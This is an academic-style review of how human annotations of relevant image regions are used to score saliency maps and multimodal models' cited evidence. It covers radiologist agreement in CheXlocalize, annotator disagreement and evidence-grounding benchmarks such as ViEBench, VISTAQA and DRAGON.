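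The average map may be too strict a baseline for photographs. If a dog is in the middle of the picture, a network that relies on the dog deserves credit for finding it, but its map may match the human map no better than a blob in the centre would. Pictures with the object near an edge would distinguish a network that finds the object from one that highlights the centre regardless. Researchers could report agreement on those pictures alone, or compare each network map with the human map for the same picture and the one for a randomly chosen picture.

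### Two groups of radiologists in CheXlocalize

The attenuation formula applies to correlations and has no simple equivalent for IoU. Researchers who use IoU usually ask a second group of people to do the task and treat that group's score as the standard. Many datasets lack the second set of annotations this requires. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) points out that ChestX-ray14, a widely used collection, has only one annotation per finding, so nobody can tell whether a low score reflects a poor method or a task on which experts would also fail.

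CheXlocalize, a dataset of chest X-rays, has annotations from two groups of radiologists. According to Stanford AIMI, the university centre that distributes it, two radiologists outlined ten conditions on 668 test X-rays from 500 patients, and their outlines are the reference. Three other radiologists outlined the same conditions and marked the most representative point of each. This second group's agreement with the reference is the human benchmark. Both groups knew which conditions each X-ray showed, so the benchmark measures how well experts locate a condition, not how well they detect it.

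The CheXlocalize study compared this benchmark with seven saliency methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Integrated Gradients, Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion. The first three ran on three network designs, and the others on one. In each case the researchers averaged the maps from an ensemble of 30 trained networks, then used a standard automatic threshold to reduce the result to a region. They scored only X-rays on which both the network and the radiologists had marked a condition, so that a missed diagnosis would not count as a badly placed map.

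Grad-CAM on a DenseNet121 network generally did best. The table compares it with the three benchmark radiologists.

| | IoU | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the ten conditions | 24.0% worse | 29.4% worse |
| Conditions on which it was significantly worse | 5 | 7 |
| Conditions on which it was significantly better | 2 | 0 |
| Largest shortfall (lung lesions) | 76.2% worse | 65.9% worse |

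Grad-CAM had a significantly higher IoU than the experts on only two conditions, atelectasis and consolidation (the filling of the lung's air spaces with fluid or other material). On consolidation, its IoU was 128% higher.

Grad-CAM did worst on small, elongated or irregular targets. The network recognised support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, with an AUC of 0.969, but the IoU of the Grad-CAM maps was only 0.163. Grad-CAM's grid had 14 by 14 cells for X-rays about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covered a square roughly 140 pixels wide. A map made of such squares can't trace a thin tube, even if the network relied only on the tube. The study concludes that researchers should not use saliency maps to judge which parts of an image a model uses, because a low score may come from the model, the map or both.

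### How well the experts agreed

The radiologists' own scores varied greatly between conditions. Their highest average IoU was 0.720, for an enlarged heart. An earlier version of the analysis, with the same two groups, reported 0.712 for an enlarged heart and 0.122 for atelectasis, and its results for lung lesions imply an expert IoU of about 0.42. Two people can trace the visible border of an enlarged heart in much the same way, but an area of atelectasis, where the lung has partly collapsed, often fades into its surroundings.

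Because of these differences, Grad-CAM did better on atelectasis than on an enlarged heart relative to the experts, even though its IoU was nearly twice as high for the heart. In that earlier version, its IoU was 0.145 for atelectasis, or 119% of the experts' IoU, and 0.275 for an enlarged heart, or 39% of the experts' IoU.

Hit rates give the experts credit for pointing to the right place even if they draw its border differently. The earlier version gives these:

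| Condition | Radiologists | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax (air outside the lung) | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Lung lesion | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Consolidation | 0.51 | 0.62 |

The perfect score for pneumothorax is weaker evidence than it looks because the test set contained only 11 cases. For consolidation, the difference between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was not statistically significant. The figure of 0.51 is more informative because it means that in about half of the X-rays, the point one expert considered most representative lay outside the area the reference group had outlined.

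Other researchers have since used the human benchmark to judge newer models. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) asked language models that accept images to give the coordinates of nine of the ten conditions, leaving out support devices. The average hit rate was 80.1% for the radiologists and 59.9% for the Grad-CAM maps. *Beyond Diagnosis* reports 49.7% for GPT-5, 39.1% for GPT-4 and 17.7% for MedGemma, a model built for medicine. Most of GPT-5's wrong locations were anatomically plausible.

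That last result suggests that these hit rates also need a floor. The heart is in nearly the same place on every frontal chest X-ray, so a program that always pointed there would score well on an enlarged heart without examining the image. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* measures such a floor for the experts by drawing a box around each of the benchmark group's outlines, moving copies of the box to other positions and scoring the copies too. A score that the displaced copies also reach is not evidence that anyone located the condition. This control matters most for conditions that cover a large area, because a large box is likely to overlap with the reference wherever it is placed.

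### When a heat map beats the experts

If a Grad-CAM map matches two experts' annotations better than three of their colleagues do, there are more likely explanations than the network being better than radiologists at locating consolidation.

The human benchmark, agreement between annotators, isn't an upper limit on a model's score. Suppose a condition covers 100 pixels, and two experts each miss 10 of them and add 10 outside, all in different places. Their outlines share 80 pixels and together cover 120, so the IoU between them is 0.67. A perfect map shares 90 pixels with either outline, and together they cover 110, for an IoU of 0.82. The perfect map scores 23% higher because only one of the two regions being compared contains errors. The same is true of correlations. If two people's maps correlate at 0.36, a perfect model would correlate with either of them at √0.36, or 0.60. Inoshita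 cites simulations by other researchers that show the same for labels.

But random mistakes are unlikely to explain an advantage as large as 128%. In the 100-pixel example, each expert would have to miss about 31 pixels and wrongly mark another 31. Even then, the map would have to be perfect, and a map made of coarse squares is far from perfect.

A systematic difference in how much the two groups marked could explain more. For example, if the reference group outlines the whole hazy area (60 pixels) and a colleague outlines only its densest part (12 pixels, all inside the reference), the colleague's IoU is 12/60, or 0.20. A heat map that covers 100 pixels, 45 of them inside the reference, has an IoU of 45/115, or 0.39. The heat map scores almost twice as high, although more than half of it lies outside the hazy area and everything the colleague marked lies within it. Reporting both coverage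 fractions would show this.

The hit rates fit this explanation, since Grad-CAM was not significantly better than the radiologists on any condition when only the location of one point counted. But the experts' low hit rate on consolidation suggests that they disagreed about its location as well as its extent. The groups may also have learned different conventions. The three benchmark radiologists were certified in Vietnam, and according to the study, institutions and countries differ in how they teach radiologists to recognise these conditions.

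A model trained on outlines can learn such conventions. *CheXseg* (2021) describes a model trained on both expert outlines and saliency maps. Its IoU was higher than the radiologists' by 156% on atelectasis, 70% on airspace opacity and 30% on pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), and lower on the other conditions. If the training outlines followed the same conventions as the reference, part of the model's lead would come from copying them, an advantage the benchmark radiologists lacked.

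Grad-CAM's IoU on consolidation was 41% lower than the experts' in the earlier version of the CheXlocalize analysis and 128% higher in the later one. The experts' score for an enlarged heart hardly changed between the versions, so most of the reversal probably comes from how the researchers produced and selected the heat maps. The result shows that the outlines of consolidation are too inconsistent to serve as a strict standard, but it is too sensitive to these choices to show that a network locates consolidation better than radiologists.

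Both groups could outline some of the X-rays again, without seeing their first attempts, to help distinguish between these explanations. If each radiologist's two outlines differed as much as the outlines of different radiologists, random error would be the main problem. If the radiologists agreed with their own first outlines and with their own group but not with the other group, the cause would be a difference in conventions, and averaging more outlines from either group would not remove it.

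### Errors that annotators share

Reliability formulas can't detect an error that every annotator makes, because they count only the differences between annotators as random error and everything the annotators share as the true map.

In Tan and Deng's brain-recording study, participants viewed photographs of Berlin streets in two blocks, and each photograph appeared in the same block for everyone. Brain responses differed somewhat between the blocks for reasons unrelated to the pictures. In every participant, this made responses to two photographs from different blocks more dissimilar than responses to two from the same block. A model that encoded only which block each photograph belonged to reached 78% of the lower estimate of the noise ceiling. After Tan and Deng subtracted each block's average response, that model's correlation with the brain data fell from 0.22 to −0.01.

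They could remove the problem because they knew which photographs belonged to which block. With relevance annotations, the shared influence is often a habit that nobody has recorded. Suppose that each person's map is the sum of three unrelated parts:

observed map = relevance + shared habit + individual error

Suppose each annotator's map is the sum of relevance, a habit that all annotators share, such as a preference for faces or for the centre of the picture, and individual error, with variances of 4, 4 and 2. Two people's maps correlate at (4 + 4)/10, or 0.8, because relevance and habit both contribute to the agreement. Averaging ten annotators' maps reduces the variance of the individual error to 0.2 and raises the reliability of the average map to 0.98. A researcher would calculate a ceiling of 0.99 and conclude that the reference is nearly perfect.

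But relevance still makes up only about half the variation in that average map. A model that tracked relevance perfectly would correlate with the map at 0.70, and so would a model that had learned only the habit. Recruiting a thousand more annotators would raise both correlations only to 0.71. Correcting for attenuation doesn't distinguish the two models either, because it divides both correlations by the same number.

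The instructions can produce shared errors too. When Mohseni and Ragan trimmed every drawing to the outline of the object, they made the annotators agree completely about the background, even where some had marked part of it on purpose. Such trimming can raise reliability while removing relevant evidence. If pathologists were told to mark only what determines a tumour's grade, they would all leave out the surrounding stroma. A split-half test would then show high agreement, even though the mask omits tissue known to predict survival.

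High reliability is therefore necessary for a precise score but does not establish validity. Adding more annotators of the same kind can't provide evidence of validity. A researcher could instead recruit people with different training, use an annotation procedure with different biases, or show new observers only the marked region and test whether they can still do the task. For a medical image, a biopsy or a later scan can show whether the disease was where the radiologists said it was.

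## Annotator disagreement as several correct answers

A picture can contain several parts that are each enough to determine the answer. In a photograph of a bicycle, one annotator may mark the handlebars, another the pedals and chain, and a third the front wheel. All three can be right, but reliability formulas treat differences between annotators as errors around one true mask. Recruiting more annotators won't identify a single correct part.

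### Sufficient regions in redundant images

A region is sufficient if it is enough by itself to reach the right answer. The condition that defined overinterpreted fragments, f(x_S) ≥ τ, also works for people if f is the share of viewers who name the object when they see only region S. A sufficient region is minimal if no smaller region inside it reaches τ. A region is necessary if f falls below τ when only that region is hidden.

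A picture is redundant if it has two or more regions that don't overlap and are each sufficient for recognising the object. For example, if a bicycle can be recognised from either its handlebars or its chain, neither part is necessary, because hiding one leaves the other visible. (This assumes that showing more of a picture never makes it harder to recognise, which is usually true.) Two careful annotators who each mark only one part can therefore mark different ones.

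Networks can also have several regions in the same picture that are each sufficient to recognise the object. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes pictures in which a small patch was enough for recognition, but removing it didn't lower the network's confidence. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) found about two minimal sufficient regions per image when regions could not overlap, and about five when two regions could share one patch. The count depends on how much of its original score the network must keep and on how researchers hide the rest of the picture. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025), for example, blurs the rest and requires at least 90% of the score for the full picture.

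### Minimal images that people can recognise

Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, searched for the smallest parts of a picture from which people can still recognise the object. They started with ten greyscale pictures, each of a different kind of object, and followed these steps:

1. Show a patch of the picture to online participants.
2. If enough of them recognise the object, make five reduced versions of the patch by cropping it or lowering its resolution.
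3. Show the reduced versions to new participants.
4. Continue with every version that people recognise, and stop at a patch when fewer than half of the viewers recognise any of its five reduced versions.

A minimal recognisable image is a patch at which the search stops. About 14,000 people viewed 3,553 patches, and each person saw only one patch from each picture. The search follows every recognisable version, so it can end at several minimal images in different parts of the same object.

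In the last step, from a minimal image to its least recognisable reduced version, the recognition rate fell by 57 percentage points on average, for example from 80% of viewers to 23%. A similar loss of detail has little effect on recognition of the full picture, because viewers can still identify the object from its other parts.

The collapse happened at the same patches for different viewers, so Ullman and colleagues infer that people share similar visual representations. If so, annotators who mark different parts of a bicycle don't necessarily see bicycles differently. Each might recognise the bicycle from the part that another annotator marked.

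The computer vision programs that Ullman and colleagues tested didn't show the same sharp drop in recognition. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* gives the drop, by a related measure, as 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the programs. However, the researchers had selected those patches by finding where people's recognition failed, and programs may fail at other patches. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* therefore describes a search for minimal images that uses the networks' own answers.

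### Sufficient input subsets for models

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, developed a way to find several separate sufficient regions for one decision by a model. Their program finds a first small set of pixels or words by removing the rest one at a time, as in the search for overinterpreted fragments. It then hides that set and searches the rest of the input for another. It stops when the remainder no longer supports the decision. The result is a collection of sets S₁, S₂, …, S_K that don't overlap and that approximately satisfy three conditions:

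1. Each set is sufficient.
2. Each set is minimal, so no smaller part of it is sufficient.
3. With all the sets hidden, what remains is not sufficient.

These sets are called sufficient input subsets. In one example, a network judged that a beer review was positive about the beer's aroma, and the program found three separate groups of words in the review that were each enough for that judgement. A researcher who reported only the first group would have given a correct but incomplete explanation.

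The sets in the collection can't overlap, so the program leaves out any alternative explanation that shares a pixel or word with a set it has already found.

A region that is enough for one observer may not be enough for another. Carter and colleagues trained two networks of different designs to recognise handwritten digits. The networks performed similarly, but the sets of pixels sufficient for one were typically insufficient for the other. In the beer reviews, the sentences people had marked as describing the aroma were often not enough for the network to keep its prediction. Models that perform similarly can therefore rely on different evidence, as the three smile classifiers appeared to do with the mouth and nose, and human marks may omit something a model needs.

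### Four ways to score the same model

Suppose the handlebars, the chain and the front wheel of the bicycle each cover 10 pixels, and each of three annotators marks a different one. A model uses only the handlebars, and its saliency map covers exactly those 10 pixels. The map's IoU with the three annotations is 1, 0 and 0. The reported score depends on how the researcher combines the annotations.

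| Reference | IoU | What it assumes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each annotator in turn, then the average | 0.33 | Every annotator's mask deserves equal weight | How well does the model match an annotator picked at random? |
| Union: pixels that anyone marked | 0.33 | All the marks are right, and a good model uses all of them | How closely does the model match all the marked evidence together? |
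| Majority: pixels that at least two annotators marked | 0 | There is one right region, and most annotators find it | Does the model use what most people marked? |
| Best-matching annotator | 1 | Each mask is a complete and acceptable answer | Does the model match at least one person? |

The majority mask is empty because no two annotators marked the same pixel, so every model would score zero against it. Majority voting makes sense when several people outline the same nodule and disagree only about its edge. When people choose between separate parts, majority voting favours the most popular part. If six of ten annotators marked the handlebars and four marked the chain, the majority mask would contain only the handlebars, and a model that used the chain would score zero.

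The average and the union give the same result here, but they can differ. Suppose another model uses 4 pixels of the handlebars, 3 of the chain and 3 of the wheel. Its IoU with the union is still 0.33, although it doesn't use the whole of any part. Its average IoU falls to 0.20 and its best match to 0.25. The union doesn't record which pixels belong together. A graded map, which shows the share of annotators who marked each pixel, has the same weakness, since all 30 pixels would have the value one third.

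For a redundant picture, the best match is the score that best measures whether the model has an acceptable reason, but it is easy to inflate. Adding annotators can raise this score but never lower it. If one careless annotator marks the pavement, a model that relies on the pavement gets a perfect score. Researchers who use the best match need to remove bad annotations first and compare models only on images with the same number of annotators.

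The best match can also be too low, because annotators may not have marked every sufficient part. Suppose each annotator picks one of the three bicycle parts at random. The probability that n annotators all miss a particular part is

(2/3)ⁿ

If one third of people would mark a given part of an image, the chance that no annotator in a random group marks it is 30% for three annotators and under 2% for ten. With few annotators, a low score may only mean that nobody happened to mark the part the model used.

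### Disagreement among radiologists and deepfake annotators

When annotators disagree about real images, it is often unclear whether several of their answers are right. Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022), in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, asked 36 radiologists to describe diagnostically relevant areas in 20 lung scans, ten malignant and ten benign. A network had misclassified five of the scans. To make a saliency map for each scan, the researchers hid small blocks of it and recorded how the network's malignancy score changed. The radiologists saw one slice of each scan with its map. They drew boxes around areas on the map and described them in the terms they would use in a report.

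The 1,009 descriptions covered 41 areas. All the radiologists who described an area agreed on its main label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", for only 5 of the 41 areas (12%).

Unanimity is a demanding standard for so many people. Each area had about 25 descriptions on average. Even if every radiologist had a 92% chance of giving the usual label, 25 of them would all agree only about 12% of the time. But average agreement was well below 92%:

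| Scans | Network was right | Network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 72% | 66% |
| Malignant | 70% | 50% |

Neither difference between the columns was statistically significant. Agreement was almost perfect on several blood vessels and on an area of the diaphragm and ribs, so most of the disagreement was about the other areas.

The radiologists' labels, "nodule" and "vessel", are competing descriptions of the same spot, and normally only one of them is right, whereas the bicycle annotators were choosing between equally good parts. Gandomkar and colleagues suggest that showing a single slice may have caused some of the disagreement. A vessel that passes straight through a slice can look like a small round nodule, and the neighbouring slices would usually show which it is. The radiologists also knew the network's decision, which may have influenced their wording. Because the saliency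 map had already drawn their attention to certain areas, the study didn't test whether they would have picked the same areas themselves.

Several correct answers are more likely when people annotate manipulated photographs. In *XPlainVerse* (2026), Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues asked people to describe the visible signs of manipulation in deepfakes, with the original photograph alongside. Five people described the same ten pictures. Their agreement was 0.5 on which person or object had changed and 0.44 on the visual evidence for the change.

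The instructions for generating such pictures typically called for two to four edits, so one annotator could mention a distorted hand and another a missing shadow, and both would be right. But Narang and colleagues had asked for all the visible signs, so an answer that mentioned only the hand was correct but incomplete. Ten pictures are too few for a precise estimate of agreement, but researchers can check each description against the record of what the editing program changed instead of relying on majority opinion.

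### The case for keeping individual annotations

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotations. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that two views can't both hold. The term excludes mistakes, such as slips of attention. Plank recommends that researchers publish each annotator's labels with information about the annotators and the procedure, and test models against the full range of answers as well as a single correct one.

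For relevance annotations, this would mean publishing every annotator's mask. Other researchers could then calculate all four scores in the bicycle example. They could not recover the three parts from the majority mask alone. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about language models' explanations of their own answers. They warn that comparing these explanations with a single human one ignores other valid ones, and recommend that plausibility tests allow for several.

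There is evidence that people often still disagree when they have more information and feel sure of their answers. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) asked five people whether a statement followed from a caption, contradicted it or neither. The same people later judged the statement against the photograph that the caption described. Of 225 statements, disagreement fell for 63 and rose for 85, with no clear change on average. Even when the five people split three to two, their mean confidence was about 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 5.4 when they were unanimous.

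Riedler and colleagues also asked for reasons. In 157 of 850 pairs of answers to statements where the pattern of disagreement had changed, the label stayed the same but the reason differed. Two people can likewise agree that a picture shows a bicycle but mark different parts, so agreement on the label does not guarantee agreement on the evidence. The researchers chose statements that were likely to be sensitive to the switch from captions to photographs, so these proportions may not hold for ordinary image labels.

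### The case for adjudicated consensus

In adjudication, annotators or senior experts review conflicting annotations and settle on an answer. This is most appropriate when the question has a factual answer, such as whether a spot on a scan is a vessel. Plank accepts that a single answer makes sense for questions people largely agree on, such as whether a picture contains a bird.

Defenders of consensus can also point out that many individual annotations are poor. *A Meta-Theory of Boundary Detection Benchmarks* (Hou, Yuille and Koch, 2013) studied photographs in which people had traced the boundaries they saw, and found that 30.9% of the boundaries were each drawn by only one annotator. Hou and colleagues paired 100 of these with boundaries that a program had found and no annotator had drawn, and asked five new people which of each pair looked stronger. They chose the program's boundary 44%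 of the time, although the benchmark would count it as a false alarm. A boundary that only one annotator drew was therefore not much more convincing than one that nobody drew.

Treating every difference between annotators' labels as a legitimate alternative can exaggerate how ambiguous images are. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, compared people's labels with those of eight networks on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with about 51 human labels each. For 50.4% of the photographs, the networks all agreed but the people did not. They describe these photographs as having multiple valid classifications, but a single dissenting vote is enough to put a photograph in this group. If each person mislabeled a random 1% of the photographs, about 40% would have at least one dissenting vote, even if none were ambiguous. Some of the ambiguity is probably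 real, since divided votes often fell on similar animals, such as cats and dogs.

Supporters of human label variation can reply that reaching high agreement may discard useful information. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), which studies the labelling of events in videos, points out that agreement can rise either because annotators stop placing boundaries arbitrarily or because meaningful differences between them disappear. If a senior radiologist persuades two colleagues to adopt a particular outline, their agreement doesn't show which happened, but publishing the original outlines alongside the agreed one would let others check.

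Defenders of consensus can answer that publishing every annotation leaves whoever uses the data to decide whether a model that relied on the pavement passes. Adjudicators can make that decision by approving a list of acceptable regions instead of a single one. For the bicycle, they could accept the handlebars, the chain and the wheel as separate masks and reject the pavement. This keeps legitimate disagreement and removes errors, provided the adjudicators can tell the two apart.

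### Asking the same person again

Repeat annotations could help explain the disagreement in CheXlocalize, and they can also help separate errors from legitimate alternatives. If an annotator marks the handlebars both times and a colleague marks the chain both times, random slips probably don't explain the difference. The two may have different but equally good preferences, or one of them may be making the same mistake twice.

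An annotator who marks the handlebars the first time and the chain the second hasn't necessarily made an error, because either part may be sufficient on its own. Researchers should therefore show annotators their first mark and ask whether they still accept it. If they do, the two marks are alternatives. If they say the first was a mistake, researchers can remove it.

Agreement can also change between rounds. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rated 250 texts for subjectivity a second time. No two annotators' original ratings had correlated above 0.24, but the correlation between these two rose to 0.678 in the second round, higher than the correlation between either annotator's own first and second ratings. The first round evidently contained a lot of inconsistency that did not come from stable differences of opinion, so the researchers would have overestimated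 the variety of views if they had stopped there.

### Showing only the marked region to a new person

Researchers can directly test whether a marked region is sufficient for recognising an object by showing new viewers only that region. If most of them recognise a bicycle from the chain alone, the chain is sufficient, even if few annotators marked it. Researchers should also show viewers other regions of the same size from the same picture, to measure how often they recognise the object without the marked region.

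The exact outline matters because Ullman and colleagues found that a small reduction can make an image unrecognisable. A good region may fail if its outline is slightly careless, so researchers should test a somewhat larger version before rejecting the region.

A region can pass the test without being good evidence. Viewers who see only railway tracks may guess "train", and they will often be right if most photographs of tracks in the collection also contain a train. Adding photographs of empty tracks would make that guess wrong more often. For medical scans, the viewers have to be specialists.

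### Asking annotators to judge each other's marks

Annotators can also accept or reject one another's marks. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried this with text in *VariErr NLI*. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, and gave a reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each reason, including their own, made sense for its label, without being told who wrote it.

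Annotators accepted 88.6% of their own reasons, and at least two of the other three annotators accepted 82.8% of all the reasons. The table shows the reasons that remained after the researchers removed the rejected ones. An agreement score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

| Reasons kept | Agreement on labels | Different labels per sentence pair |
|---|---|---|
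| All | 0.35 | 1.76 |
| Those their own author accepted | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Those the other annotators accepted | 0.69 | 1.28 |

Agreement was bound to rise somewhat, because removing rejected labels also removes some conflicts. But annotators rejected 11% of their own reasons, which is good evidence that some of the original variation was error. Error didn't explain all of it, because some sentence pairs still had more than one label after the stricter check.

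Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used these judgements to work out where disagreement comes from. Their model predicts whether a judge will accept a label from how difficult the item is, who wrote the label, who is judging it, and how well that author and judge tend to agree. It is reasonable to assume a single shared answer if item difficulty explains most of the disagreement, but if differences between people or pairs of people explain most of it, annotators may have stable interpretations of their own.

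The standard deviations of the influences, on the model's scale, were 0.97 for items, 1.08 for judges, 0.48 for pairs and 0.13 for authors. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual interpretations describe the task better than one shared truth. But the large figure for items makes a mixture of the two at least as plausible, and four annotators are too few to estimate differences between people precisely. Chew and colleagues also warn that a stable pattern doesn't prove that both interpretations are valid. Two annotators may agree because they share a bad rule of thumb, or disagree because only one is an expert.

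With images, the wording of the question would affect the result. Someone who marked the handlebars might say no to "Would you have marked the chain?" but yes to "Is the chain enough to recognise the bicycle?" Only the second question tests whether the chain is an acceptable alternative. The answer is still an opinion. If annotators reject a region but new viewers reliably recognise the object from it, the viewers' performance is better evidence than the annotators' opinion of whether the region is sufficient.

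## Annotated evidence in tests of models that answer questions about images

A multimodal model takes text and images together, so people can ask it different questions about the same photograph. The relevant region depends on the question, as it did for the people who uncovered blurred pictures in VQA-HAT. Benchmarks for these models therefore use an evidence box, a rectangle or mask marking the part of the image needed to answer a particular question.

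Many of these models can also indicate their evidence, either by drawing boxes or masks or by cropping and enlarging part of the picture before they answer. Researchers can then compare the model's region directly with the annotated one, without a saliency map.

### Declared and used evidence

A model's declared evidence is the image region it gives as the basis for its answer. Its used evidence is the region that influenced the answer, which researchers can test by changing that region and asking the question again. The two can differ, just as shoppers in the stocking experiment were influenced by position but gave other reasons for their choices.

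Four benchmarks from 2026 handle this distinction differently. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced ViEBench, which scores the crops that models zoom in on. *VISTAQA* (Nasr Azadani, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires an answer and a mask that supports it. *DRAGON* (Kaniyar Narayana Iyengar, Ravi Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses charts, maps, circuits and other diagrams. It gives the model the correct answer and requires boxes that justify it. *VIGOR* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) gives the model a picture with a caption and records the model's attention from each word in the caption to each part of the picture, without requiring the model to provide evidence.

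| Benchmark | What researchers score | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ViEBench | The crop a model requests before answering | Declared; the model sees the crop but may not use it |
| VISTAQA | A mask that accompanies the answer | Declared |
| DRAGON | Boxes that justify a given answer | Declared |
| VIGOR | Attention weights | A rough estimate of used evidence |

In VIGOR, Chen and colleagues tested three models that developers had further trained to locate objects or to tie their reasoning to image regions. These models' attention scores were at most 0.4 percentage points higher than those of the original models. Such training may therefore improve the evidence a model declares without changing the evidence it uses. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a model can attend to a region without using it, so the result isn't conclusive.

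### How annotators choose the evidence

| Benchmark | Size | Annotation rule | People | Unclear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViEBench | 200 questions | "Minimal indispensable evidence" | Number not stated | Senior reviewers refine or discard them |
| VISTAQA | 1,157 questions | All relevant regions and nothing else | 12 | At least two senior researchers reach a consensus |
| DRAGON | 2,445 test questions | The smallest set of regions that justifies the answer | 6, with 2 per question | A senior annotator decides, and only consensus or majority evidence stays |
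| VIGOR | 31,433 masks on 1,000 images | The region that supports a concept, such as "red" or "sitting" | 3, who checked a sample of 500 | Three models vote |

Annotators can disagree about what to mark even under a strict rule. One question in ViEBench asks about the colour of the hat on a child in a yellow shirt. The hat alone shows the colour, but the shirt identifies the child, so one annotator could reasonably box the hat and another the whole child.

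Kaniyar Narayana Iyengar and colleagues measured agreement between annotators on 100 questions from each of two datasets, using kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. When the evidence had to cover every step of the reasoning, kappa was 0.66 for charts and 0.46 for circuits. When it had to cover only the main evidence, kappa was 0.59 for charts and 0.54 for circuits. These figures cover only cases in which annotators chose from ready-made regions, and annotators who drew their own boxes would probably have agreed less.

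Models also influenced what people chose. In DRAGON, models suggested evidence before annotators selected it. In VISTAQA, two language models each wrote five candidate questions with answers for an image, and annotators usually picked one. People wrote or corrected questions where the models kept failing, mostly those that involve counting. A person approved each item in both benchmarks, but the models' suggestions could have drawn people's attention away from evidence they would have marked on their own.

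### What happens when unclear items are dropped

Discarding unclear items makes a box outside the annotated region more likely to be a real error, because only one region then contains the evidence needed to answer the question. However, the score no longer describes performance on ordinary questions, many of which have several possible sources of evidence.

Suppose a model always draws its box around valid evidence, and 20 of 100 questions have two equally good regions. If annotators record one region for each question and the model picks between the two at random, it will match them on about 90 questions. If the researchers discard those 20 questions, the same model scores 100%. Both scores are correct, but readers can't compare them without knowing how many questions the researchers discarded.

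DRAGON's rule has a different effect because it removes individual regions as well as settling disputes about whole questions. Suppose one annotator includes a map's legend, the other doesn't, and the senior annotator leaves it out. A model that boxes the legend loses points for evidence that a trained annotator considered necessary. Kaniyar Narayana Iyengar and colleagues accept that annotators may choose different but equally valid sets of evidence, especially when a question takes several steps.

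### Right and wrong crops in ViEBench

ViEBench contains 100 perception questions, which ask what is visible, and 100 reasoning questions, which also require background knowledge or several steps of inference. The evidence covers an average of 0.32% of the picture for perception questions and 0.63% for reasoning questions, so models often benefit from zooming in.

For a crop C and an evidence box E, the score is

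overlap = the larger of |C ∩ E| / |E| and |C ∩ E| / |C|

These are the two coverage fractions from *Shared Interest*. A crop counts as grounded if the overlap is above 0.5. Li and colleagues sort results by whether the crop is grounded and whether the answer is right, which gives four outcomes. The table shows these outcomes for the reasoning questions.

| Model | Questions with a zoom | Grounded, right | Grounded, wrong | Ungrounded, right | Ungrounded, wrong |
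|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 95 | 56% | 13% | 17% | 15% |
| Mini-o3 | 97 | 47% | 28% | 11% | 14% |
| DeepEyes | 100 | 27% | 13% | 33% | 27% |
| Thyme | 7 | 29% | 0% | 57% | 14% |

Right answers with an ungrounded crop make up 57% of Thyme's results, the highest share of any model, but this figure evidently represents only four answers. The percentages seem to count only questions on which the model zoomed. Thyme zoomed on 7, and its four percentages correspond exactly to 2, 0, 4 and 1 of them. DeepEyes provides much stronger evidence, since it zoomed every time and 33 of its 60 right answers came with an ungrounded crop.

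Mini-o3 shows the opposite problem. Its crops were grounded 78% of the time on both kinds of question, but its accuracy fell from 73% on perception to 58% on reasoning, so it evidently had difficulties beyond finding the evidence. In another example, the model Pixel Reasoner cropped the right child but then described the child as sitting instead of standing.

The overlap rule favors large crops. A crop of the whole picture always counts as grounded because it contains the evidence box. A crop of the left or right half, chosen at random, would contain a tiny box about half the time. Mini-o3 and the Qwen models generally made crops much larger than the evidence, while DeepEyes made tighter ones, so the rule probably widens the gap between their scores. A model may need some of the surroundings to interpret a detail. Reporting the average crop size and the score of random crops of the same size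 would separate useful context from a lack of precision.

### Scores for masks and diagrams

VISTAQA combines the answer and the mask into one score for each question:

score = √(max(A, 0.1) × max(M, 0.1))

Here A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and M is the average IoU between the model's masks and the annotated ones. Missing and extra masks count as zero overlap. A right answer with an M of 0.2 scores 0.45. A right answer with no overlap and a wrong answer with a perfect mask both score 0.32.

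The best system, GPT-5.4 Thinking paired with a separate outlining program, averaged 45.5 out of 100. The lowest possible score for a question is 10, because neither part can count for less than 0.1. In 314 of the questions, the thing asked about isn't there, and a model gets full marks for the mask by drawing nothing. A system that answered every question wrongly and never drew a mask would average 15.9, which is higher than the averages of 4 of the 14 systems.

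An empty mask is also weak evidence that a model detected something was missing. Across all systems, 21.8% of responses to these 314 questions had an empty mask but a wrong answer.

DRAGON's main measure merges all the model's boxes into one region, merges the annotated boxes into another and computes the IoU of the two regions. Scores were averaged over three prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best results on one set of maps (28.4%) and on science diagrams (23.8%). On circuits, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, reached only 5.6%. In one example, a model had to justify the answer 36 by boxing two points on a chart, 64 and 28. None of the eight models located both points precisely, and they boxed titles, axes or whole lines instead.

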